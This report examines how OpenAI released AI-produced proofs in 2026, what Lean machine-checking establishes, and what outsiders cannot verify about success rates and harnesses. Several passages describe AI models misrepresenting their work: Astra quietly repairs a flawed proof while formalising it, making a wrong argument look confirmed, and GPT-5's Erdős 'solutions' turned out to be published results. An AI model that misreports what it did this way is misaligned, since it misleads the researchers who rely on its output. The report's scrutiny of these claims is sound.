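The October release consisted of 722 manuscripts in a public GitHub repository. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences, supporting arguments and alternative proofs, so there are far fewer separate discoveries than manuscripts. Anyone may reuse the manuscripts under an open licence, and OpenAI promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

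The claims cover some of the best-known problems in mathematics. One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis predicts that every zero of this function (a point where its value is 0) in a certain strip has a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the hypothesis but would go far beyond what mathematicians had managed. Other manuscripts claim to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, about the difficulty of finding even approximate answers to certain puzzles, and to settle a question about operator algebras that dates from the 1940s.

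These results came from a test in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its new model. The company had expanded its evaluations because its models were reaching the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal. It then published the results it considered significant enough. Dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and one family may cover several questions.

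Most results followed one fixed procedure, and OpenAI identified exceptions, including the zeta-function result and a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. People also edited the zeta manuscript to make it easier to read. OpenAI gave the average computing per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. Outsiders can't readily convert that figure into dollars or arithmetic operations, the units researchers usually use to compare models.

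OpenAI also published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It gave no account of how the model had reached its results for the other 362. The August release had included a narration for every solution.

Lean formalisations covered about 42% of the main results shortly after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Its total of 719 excludes three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day over an error. OpenAI promised to add more formalisations and acknowledged that some of the unformalised results could have problems. Specialists would have to check those manuscripts by reading them, which was difficult because OpenAI had released hundreds of papers on a single day.

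OpenAI withheld the prompts, the computing used for each problem, and the model's name. Its announcement called the model an "internal frontier model" and linked those words to the Navier–Stokes result, so it was probably the system that produced that result or a closely related one. The company gave no release date for it.

### Three routes in one announcement

On 26 October OpenAI announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics, and released each field's results in a different way. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its models' manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still had to turn into understanding. OpenAI therefore asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study the results and explain them to their colleagues. It said these experts had recommended the three release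 methods, and that it did not yet know which would work best.

The groups' terms were fairly generous. According to The Tribune, members were unpaid volunteers who could discuss the work and publish their conclusions. OpenAI would claim no academic credit for the discoveries. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that members would get credit for what they wrote and be responsible for acknowledging earlier researchers whose ideas the models had used. But OpenAI had decided whom to approach first, a practice that the advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study had warned against the day before.

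#### Harmonic analysis: direct release

The mathematics result concerns the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can sometimes focus strongly in one place, but if the conjecture is true, this focusing cannot last, and the waves are much more spread out at a typical moment. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof for any number of dimensions.

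Proving this conjecture in all dimensions would also prove two other famous conjectures that follow from it. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how small a region can be if a needle inside it can point in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved it in three dimensions in 2025.

OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The company then consulted outside experts, who advised it to publish directly. OpenAI announced the result and put both versions on GitHub eight days after the model produced the proof. No group had privileged access to the proof, so any mathematician could start explaining it on equal terms.

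#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis: release with explainers

The second result concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver must set true-or-false switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of switches.

OpenAI's model produced an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, and which even counts all the solutions. If it is correct, researchers will have to reconsider hundreds of papers that used the hypothesis to argue that other problems have no fast solution. The practical effect may be small for now, because a subexponential running time can still be enormous. The algorithm also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to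 check is also quick to solve.

OpenAI published the paper and a Lean formalisation on GitHub. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the formalisation proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper does, but still strong enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

OpenAI asked three specialists to lead the effort to explain the result. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, of the University of California San Diego, had helped to propose the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted it publicly. The choice was sensible because Impagliazzo and Paturi had built much of their careers on the hypothesis and had little reason to accept too easily a proof that would overturn it. The three spent ten days making the argument more readable before its release, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja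 obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

In an open letter, the group stressed that taking part did not certify the result. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that Williams added that the group's members had signed no confidentiality agreement and would receive no payment. In the letter, the group also asked other researchers who should see AI results early, how to reward the people who check and explain them, and how to support students. Because the paper and the code were already public, critics did not need to wait for the group's answers or its verdict on the proof.

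Hours after the announcement, Anthropic said that its model had found a nearly identical refutation on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's. The three specialists are now helping to organise a review of both companies' claims. In an AFP interview, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that a human who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind the solution, which is often more valuable. Access to the model would be the closest substitute, he said, and neither the explainers nor the Lean files could supply that. Paturi said that publishing a proof does not give everyone equal access to the tools that found it.

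#### Quantum field theory: release deferred

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the Millennium Prize problem, mathematicians must construct the theory rigorously, without approximations, and prove that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

OpenAI claimed only the first half of this, but it also claimed to have constructed quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all the known particles. The manuscript supporting these claims was 1,147 pages long, and on 26 October only a small group could read it.

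The model had produced the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and the one for quantum chromodynamics on 18 September. In its announcement, quoted at length in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI said it had waited for the Lean version because the work was so long and complex. It finished formalising the Yang–Mills part on 16 October. That explains the delay before the announcement, but not why OpenAI kept the manuscript private afterwards.

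OpenAI left that decision to a committee. It had asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form and lead it, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). Gross recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. Jaffe and Edward Witten had written the official description of the problem, so Jaffe was particularly well placed to judge the claim. The committee chose to prepare its own account before releasing the model's material.

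The committee released the material in two stages. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking that the definitions in the Lean code matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. They promised a full day's notice of any release. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that on 9 November they announced that material would appear on GitHub the next day, though part of it would still be missing. The Lean code for Yang–Mills, about a million lines long, appeared on 10 November without the manuscript in ordinary language or anything on the other two theories.

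Withholding the manuscript soon made less sense. Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of the Yang–Mills proof from it and publishing them, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University. Readers could not compare these explanations with the original manuscript.

On 25 November the committee released the manuscript and everything else it had received from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew about. It said it would publish any further material as it arrived. In the accompanying statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that physicists should settle the rules for such delays through open discussion, preferably under a professional society, and that the committee would not hold anything back until then.

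The committee still thought a short, fixed delay was useful, citing what it had found during this one. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim had been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on. These findings are good reasons for experts to examine such a claim, but weaker reasons for secrecy, because outsiders could have examined the same code at the same time.

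Secrecy more clearly hindered scrutiny of the claim about the Standard Model. When OpenAI made the announcement, Woit could only guess what its "unified completion" was. After the Lean release, which did not cover that part, he suspected it was a version of a simple unified theory called SU(5), without the Higgs field that gives particles their mass. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that the released manuscript contains an SU(5) theory with no Higgs field, and Woit argues that the theory therefore has nothing to do with the Standard Model. Physicists had to wait 30 days before they could check that objection against the text.

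The table below lists what outsiders received from each release and what OpenAI withheld when it announced the result.

| Release | What outsiders received | What OpenAI withheld at the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, July 2025 | Written proofs, score and test conditions | Model, training method and cost |
| First Proof, February 2026 | All ten attempts, an account of human help and simulated examples of the exchanges | Model and a full record of the exchanges |
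| Gluon formula, February 2026 | Paper with human authors | Internal model that proved the formula |
| Unit distances, May 2026 | Proof | Model |
| Ten results, August 2026 | 249-page paper, Lean files, narrated reasoning and the total price of the tokens | Prompts, original reasoning, number of failures and model (a version of Astra followed in September) |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Paper, Lean files and computing figures, all after the press call | Proof at first; model and its name |
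| 722 manuscripts, 6 October 2026 | Manuscripts, Lean files for some, ten reasoning summaries, average computing and the number of problems posed | Prompts, computing for each problem, list of failures, model and its name |
| Local smoothing, 26 October 2026 | Written proof and Lean files | Model |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October 2026 | Written proof and Lean files, with a group to explain them | Model |
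| Quantum field theory, 26 October 2026 | Yang–Mills Lean code on 10 November; manuscript and remaining material on 25 November | All the evidence, except to the committee; model |

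## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

When a proof passes Lean's check, readers know that one exact statement, written in code, follows from a short list of assumptions. They don't have to trust OpenAI or see the model that wrote the proof. But people still have to read the code to learn whether that statement matches the claim in the announcement, and they may learn little from the check about the paper published with the proof.

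Until very recently, producing machine-checked proofs was "excruciatingly tedious", as Cook (2026) wrote in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. AI models now do most of this work, so a company can publish a formal proof along with its paper.

### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first need a definition of "even", for instance that *n* is even if *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contains this definition and many others. They then write the statement that for any *m* and *n*, if both are even, then *m* + *n* is even.

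People and AI models usually write the proof with tactics, which are commands such as simplifying an expression or splitting a problem into cases. Lean turns these into a proof term, a complete, detailed record of the argument. In this example, the term starts from a number *a* with *m* = *a* + *a* and a number *b* with *n* = *b* + *b*. It then supplies the number *a* + *b* and a proof that *m* + *n* = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*).

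Finally, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof term follows from the rules of logic and that the whole term proves the stated theorem. If the author had supplied *a* + *b* + 1 by mistake, the equation would be false and the kernel would reject the term. The kernel works the same way whoever wrote the proof, as noze points out, so an unreliable AI model can waste computing time but should not be able to get a bad proof accepted.

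### What people still have to trust or read

The table lists the main ways in which a proof that Lean accepts could still mislead its readers.

| What could go wrong | How someone could find out |
|---|---|
| The kernel has a bug and accepts an invalid step | Run the proof through another, independently written kernel |
| The author has added an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof | Ask Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem; Mathlib rests on three standard ones |
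| The proof contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step | Search the files, or look at the list of axioms |
| The proof uses a shortcut such as "native_decide", which relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel | Search the files, or look at the list of axioms |
| A definition is wrong | Read the definition |
| The formal statement differs from the paper's claim | Compare the two |

Software can find a hidden assumption or a missing step. Finding a wrong definition takes a reader who knows the subject.

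OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 did well on everything software can test. According to noze, the ten main files contained no "sorry", no added axioms and no "native_decide". OpenAI also listed the twelve main theorems by their names in the code, so a reader comparing the claims could start with twelve statements instead of 249 pages. But in the same list, OpenAI described the review of the files as "agent-reviewed", and no peer review had begun.

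Leo de Moura, a co-founder of Lean, said at a Stanford symposium that checking whether the statements and definitions express what the paper means is "still going to be a human activity", The Stanford Daily reported. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on formalisation, said there that existing libraries lack a lot of mathematics. An AI model that formalises recent research may therefore have to write many definitions itself, which gives it more chances to get one wrong.

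### How a wrong definition can prove anything

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To state it in Lean, an author needs a definition of "prime". A correct one is that *n* is prime if it is greater than 1 and every number that divides it is either 1 or *n*.

Suppose the author instead writes that *some* number that divides *n* is either 1 or *n*. Since 1 divides everything, every number counts as "prime". The conjecture becomes trivial, because any even number *n* is the sum of 1 and *n* − 1. Lean would accept this proof, with no "sorry" and no extra axioms, and the theorem could still be named "Goldbach".

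Anyone who read the definition would notice the mistake. Mistakes are harder to notice in real definitions, which refer to other definitions, sometimes through many layers. Lean also has conventions that can surprise people who don't use it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example about the smallest member of a set of whole numbers. If the set is empty, a mathematician would say it has no smallest member, but Lean's usual function returns 0. A translator who uses this function can define a number that doesn't exist and then prove things about it.

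Mistakes like this have spoiled a large project. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems). Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, checked a book for which Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements, and he could not find one without a fatal error. These were comments in an online discussion about particular books, and nobody had audited all 26. Still, Meta had checked the translations for accuracy mainly with other AI models, so the episode is a good reason not to rely much on the label "agent-reviewed".

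OpenAI's formal statements have held up better, although the physicists' committee had to write stronger tests for the Yang–Mills theorem.

### Why the Navier–Stokes code and paper do not match

OpenAI says its Navier–Stokes repository contains Lean formalisations "of the results presented in" its paper. Bastounis and colleagues, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, tested whether the code follows the paper. They took a fixed version of the code, chose two estimates from the paper and looked for the Lean theorems closest to them. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. In their prompts, they told Astra that they already suspected a bad translation, which could have encouraged it to find one, so the team's comparison by hand is the better evidence. It took two weeks of detailed checking to find the mismatch between the paper and the code, according to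 Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

One discrepancy is in Lemma 8.6, a smaller result used to prove the main theorem. The lemma concerns the solution of an equation involving a known function *F*. The paper claims that controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* is enough to control the first *m* derivatives of the solution. The Lean version requires *m* + 5, so it assumes more about *F* and proves a weaker result.

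The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both break *F* into waves of different frequencies. Solving the equation can multiply a wave of frequency *k* by roughly |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can multiply it by up to about |*k*|^*m* more. If *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, the waves in *F* shrink like 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4), which leaves terms of about 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions these add up to a finite total, so the paper's estimate works. The Lean proof uses a general result that requires terms of about 1/|*k*|⁴, so it has to assume a bound on one more derivative.

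The other discrepancy is larger because the argument changes as well as the estimate. It occurs in a part of the proof showing that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean version also uses the difference's gradient, meaning how steeply it changes from place to place. For one step, the paper cites a published theorem, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact. A Lean proof has to derive everything from the axioms, so its author has good reason to avoid difficult theorems that nobody has yet formalised.

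Bastounis and colleagues attribute such changes to the way AI models produce formal proofs. The model reads the written proof, attempts a version in Lean and revises it until Lean accepts something. Lean tests only whether the final version proves the theorem, so the model can replace any step. To demonstrate this, the team gave Astra a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who took Astra's code as a check on the written argument would have concluded that the argument was right.

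None of this shows that OpenAI failed to solve the problem. The kernel checks the reasoning in the code without using the paper, so the theorem stands as long as its formal statement is right. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to the Hindustan Times. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, quotes him on the paper: "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong". He added that the team was not saying it was correct either.

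OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova, and told the Hindustan Times that its models might have produced two different proofs. This is plausible, since one model found the proof and another, Astra, formalised it. But the mismatch means the Lean check doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct, and the paper is the only version most mathematicians could realistically read. They will have to check its 166 pages in the ordinary way. Fabian Circelli, one of the study's three authors, complained to Reed that formalisation "is trying to replace peer review".

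Bastounis and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that no AI model can translate all mathematical writing faithfully. A text may refer to "the least *n*" with some property without establishing that any such *n* exists, and a faithful translator would have to find out before translating it. The team shows that no computer program can settle every such question, even with a device that could predict whether any given program will ever stop. The mathematics may be right, but it concerns all possible texts, and human translators face the same obstacle. It does not prevent a specialist, or perhaps a better AI model, from translating a particular paper correctly. The two mismatches and the demonstrations with Astra are better evidence about current practice.

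A paper can also claim more than its code proves without either being wrong. Root.cz reported, for example, that the Lean refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis proves a slightly weaker running-time limit than the paper claims. A weaker limit can be enough. Suppose a paper proves a limit of 2^√*n* steps for a puzzle with *n* switches, while the code proves only 2^(*n*/log *n*). Both grow more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for any fixed *c* above zero, so either would refute a hypothesis that the time must grow exponentially. But a computer scientist who wanted to use the 2^√*n* limit in later work would have to check the paper's argument for it.

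### Withdrawals, revisions and the formalised share

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 allows a rough comparison between results with and without Lean proofs. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs, but according to Infobae, the share of main results that had one was still about 42% at the end of November.

According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), one of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October contained a sign error that invalidated its main argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. All three came from a group of results without Lean proofs, according to TheZvi (2026). A formal check would probably have caught the error. An AI model can silently repair a small slip while translating a proof into Lean, but if the error makes the conclusion false, there is no valid proof to find.

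Accounts differ on who noticed the error. OpenAI said it found the error in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credited outside experts.

OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts. It repaired some proofs, corrected some claims, clarified assumptions and updated a citation. It isn't clear whether any of the fourteen had Lean proofs. Even if they did, the revisions would be a poor test of Lean, because the kernel can detect only some of these faults. A gap in a proof would stop the check, but an outdated citation wouldn't, nor would an unclear assumption in the paper if the code stated it correctly.

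TheZvi argues that OpenAI's own checking must be fairly good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. That is some evidence, but it was early to draw that conclusion. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a Lean proof. That is far below the overall share of 42%, so the formalisations may be concentrated in other fields, although 30 manuscripts is a small sample. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

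Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have taken OpenAI little effort and spared specialists from sorting through hundreds of papers to find the ones a computer had already checked.

### What the check leaves open

A theorem that the kernel accepts may already have been proved by someone else. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Dir.bg's *Учените разобличиха фалшив "математически пробив" на GPT-5* reported that GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers and that OpenAI deleted the posts. If OpenAI had formalised those solutions, Lean could have accepted all ten and Bloom's objection would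 still have held.

The check can't measure importance either. Lean checks a proof about even numbers in the same way as one about Navier–Stokes. Choosing the question may also require an expert, because some open problems are worded so loosely that a valid proof can miss what their authors meant. In February, members of the Lean community (2026) discussed a text that makes this point about AI research agents.

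A machine-checked proof also can't establish who deserves credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that OpenAI started working on Navier–Stokes after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied it. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness, but the code would pass Lean's check whether or not OpenAI's model had the idea independently.

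Understanding is harder to provide than any of these. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans" but thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

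Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls the missing work "proof digestion", which includes simplifying a proof, explaining it, and connecting it to earlier results and new questions. He told the Stanford symposium that the right measure of success is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". By that standard, the Navier–Stokes proof had not yet succeeded. Buzzard similarly complained at the Royal Society in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

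OpenAI did more of that job with its May result on unit distances by sending the proof privately to outside mathematicians before announcing it. Nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper, so readers got an explanation from people who understood the argument. This takes far more expert time than a Lean check, and nobody could have done it for 372 families of results on the same day.

### Why mathematics can separate the proof from the method

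A proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, so OpenAI could withhold its model and prompts without weakening the evidence for any theorem that had passed the check.

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published only results it considered significant. This selection does not weaken the verified proofs among them, but the strength of most empirical evidence depends on how it was collected. Suppose a drug company tested 4,000 useless compounds, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work. About 200 would appear to work, and if the company published only those trials, each could look convincing. Readers would have to know about the other 3,800 to realise that the 200 successes were probably luck.

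Some scientific findings, like mathematical proofs, can be checked without knowing how the AI model that produced them works. If a model predicts the shape of a protein, for example, a laboratory can measure the protein and compare. But this takes equipment and time, and the measurement has some error. One successful comparison is also little evidence that the model's next prediction will be right, whereas a valid proof covers every case of its theorem.

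Even in mathematics, the separation applies only to the theorems, not to claims about how often the model succeeds or how much help it needs.

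## What can outsiders not test when the model, prompts and failures are withheld?

Even if the proofs in OpenAI's October release are sound, they can't support the company's claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Three employees could obtain the same Lean file in different ways. One types in the problem and gets the proof back three hours later. Another runs the model 200 times and keeps the only run that worked. The third reads a failed attempt, notices a promising idea in it and tells the model to develop that idea. Lean accepts the file in every case, so a reader who has only the file can't tell which employee produced it or how much it cost, even though the second employee spent about 200 times as much as the first.

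### Has anyone rerun the problems?

Andrew Sutherland objected that the single-prompt claim stays unverified until outsiders can run the model. His objection still applied at the end of November, when Infobae described the model as not yet public. Outsiders cannot repeat the October runs unless OpenAI gives them private access. The advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study said that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, although Engadget described the group as having confirmed them.

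The claim is unverified but not far-fetched. OpenAI says it intends to release the model, and customers could then quickly expose a false claim. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic also said that Claude Fable, a model already available to the public, had reproduced about half of the ten August results within 24 hours (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*). If a rival's public model could do that, OpenAI's internal model could plausibly have solved the problems without much help.

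Alpöge's test was not a replication, however, because he used a different model and OpenAI had not published its prompts. OpenAI had published its solutions, which a model with web access might find. Even without web access, the model's task is easier if the user knows that a conjecture is false and can tell it to look for a counterexample instead of a proof.

Any later rerun of the October problems will face the same difficulty, because OpenAI put the proofs on GitHub and future training data may include them. A fair test would need the exact version that OpenAI used, without internet access. Otherwise, outsiders would have to test the released model on unsolved problems, and the ones it failed to solve in OpenAI's own evaluation would be a good place to start.

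With the original version of the model, outsiders could check whether OpenAI had kept only the lucky runs from many attempts. They could choose 20 of the October problems at random and run the model once on each. If it has a 90% chance of solving such a problem in one attempt, they should see about 18 successes. If the chance is only 5%, they should see about one. At the average time OpenAI reported, the test would take about 60 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

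Outsiders could more easily test the mathematical results that Meta reported a few days before OpenAI's release. Meta said Muse Spark had helped mathematicians co-author six papers that solved five open problems in fields such as probability and differential equations, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The mathematicians reportedly used the model's "Thinking Mode" in an ordinary chat window, so anyone with access to the same product could try it on questions of their own.

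Meta, though, claimed that Muse Spark had helped experts, so anyone repeating the work would need the experts' side of the conversation as well as the original problem. Meta also runs the model on its own servers and can change it at any time. Using a public product removes the biggest obstacle to replication, but readers would still need the transcripts and the number of other conversations that led nowhere.

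### How many attempts lie behind a success?

If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is about 63%, so a company that makes 100 attempts will probably have a success to publish even though the model fails 99% of the time.

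| Chance of success in one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Repetition probably helps less than this in practice. A model may make the same mistake on every attempt, and if the problem is beyond its ability, then *p* is zero and no number of attempts will help. But mathematics is unusually well suited to repeated attempts, because Lean can identify the one that worked. In a field where each answer takes weeks to check, a company would struggle to find the one right answer among 100 to publish.

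OpenAI published 372 families of results after posing roughly 4,000 problems, a ratio of 9.3%. A model that solves 9.3% of problems at the first attempt could have produced roughly that figure. So could a model that has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and gets 100 attempts at each problem, which would give about 381 solutions. A mathematician who made only one attempt at a problem would be about 90 times as likely to solve it with the first model.

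If OpenAI's account of one prompt to one agent is accurate, it rules out the second model for nearly all the papers. But the account doesn't show how many approaches the agent tried and abandoned in its three hours.

The published figures put limits on the success rate. If each family answers a different problem that OpenAI posed, the model succeeded on at least 9.3% of them. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only what it considered significant. According to Infobae, the company also says thousands of problems remained unsolved. If that means at least 2,000, the model solved no more than about half.

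Even the lower limit is uncertain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the release as covering "purported progress" on 372 problems, and progress may fall well short of a solution. The claimed result on the zeta function, for example, leaves the Riemann hypothesis open. The company also used a different procedure for a few results, and a reader measuring the standard procedure should exclude them. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, and counting only those would lower the limit to around 4%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 50%, depending partly on what counts as a success.

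The overall success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed some of its own problems, Infobae reports, but this is unconfirmed, and OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked. Suppose that 3,000 of the problems came from the mathematical literature and the model invented the other 1,000. If it solved 72 of the first group and 300 of the second, its overall rate would still be 9.3%, but its rate on problems from the literature would be only 2.4%.

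The August release supports much weaker conclusions because OpenAI did not say how many problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI called the ten results "a selection", so the model might have solved nearly every problem it tried or less than 1% of them. Readers learned that it could solve at least ten hard problems, which was impressive, but not how likely it was to solve another.

Outsiders also need the missing count to work out the full cost of each solution, because the average of about $200 excludes failed attempts. Assuming each failure cost as much as a success, the full cost per solution was $2,000 if the model solved one problem in ten, and $20,000 if it solved one in a hundred. Failures may well cost more than successes, since a model can stop when it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until its budget runs out.

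Readers knew that OpenAI believed at least five of its ten First Proof answers were probably correct, but ten problems are a small sample. If they were typical of research problems, a score of five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% for the true success rate. The score also reflects help from staff. According to The Sociable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the exercise a "side-sprint" and said its methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

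### How much of a score belongs to the model?

Even when a developer reports every attempt, the result may depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that uses features designed by OpenAI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

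A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It gives the model the current state of the environment, passes on the model's next move and controls how much of the session remains available to the model. The features OpenAI designed deal with how much remains available. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness may have to shorten the record of earlier moves. If the shortened record omits a rule the model worked out earlier, the model has to work it out again.

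The foundation treats 62.7% as the score for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all with the same standard harness. A customer who plans to use OpenAI's own features may find the 99.9% score more useful. But if OpenAI had published only the higher score, without describing the harness, most readers would have credited the model with 37 percentage points that depended on the extra software.

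In this case an outside organisation ran the tests and could report both figures. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for the October mathematics, and the phrase "a single agent" doesn't specify which tools the agent had or how often it could revise its work. If the agent could send each draft to Lean, read the error message and try again, it might make hundreds of corrections before producing a proof, and OpenAI could still truthfully describe the process as one prompt to one agent. A mathematician using the same model in a plain chat window might do much worse.

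The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence of what roughly 10,000 agents can do together. Without access to the system, outsiders can't test whether 100 agents would have succeeded, or whether a single agent would have if it had run for long enough.

### Did the key ideas come from somewhere else?

A model can produce a correct proof whose main idea came from someone else. Readers can sometimes discover this from the literature. In 2025, they found that GPT-5's supposed solutions to Erdős problems were already in published papers. The unit-distance proof of May 2026 was less clear-cut. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood and her colleagues found "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". She said a human who knew of those results and left them out would have committed professional malpractice.

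The Yang–Mills proof also builds on earlier techniques, which Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He still called OpenAI's proof a very important milestone. But completing an existing programme is different from inventing one, and Witten expects a proof of the mass gap to be far off, partly because he knows of no similar work for a model to build on.

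Outsiders can tell from the proofs and the literature that two arguments are similar, but not whether the model learned the idea from an earlier paper or arrived at it independently. Mathematicians should credit the earlier work either way, but the difference matters a lot for judging the model, because a model that depends on finding the main idea in its training data may fail on a problem where the idea isn't there. To find out, somebody would have to search the training data, which OpenAI has not published, and a search for exact wording could still miss the same idea in different notation.

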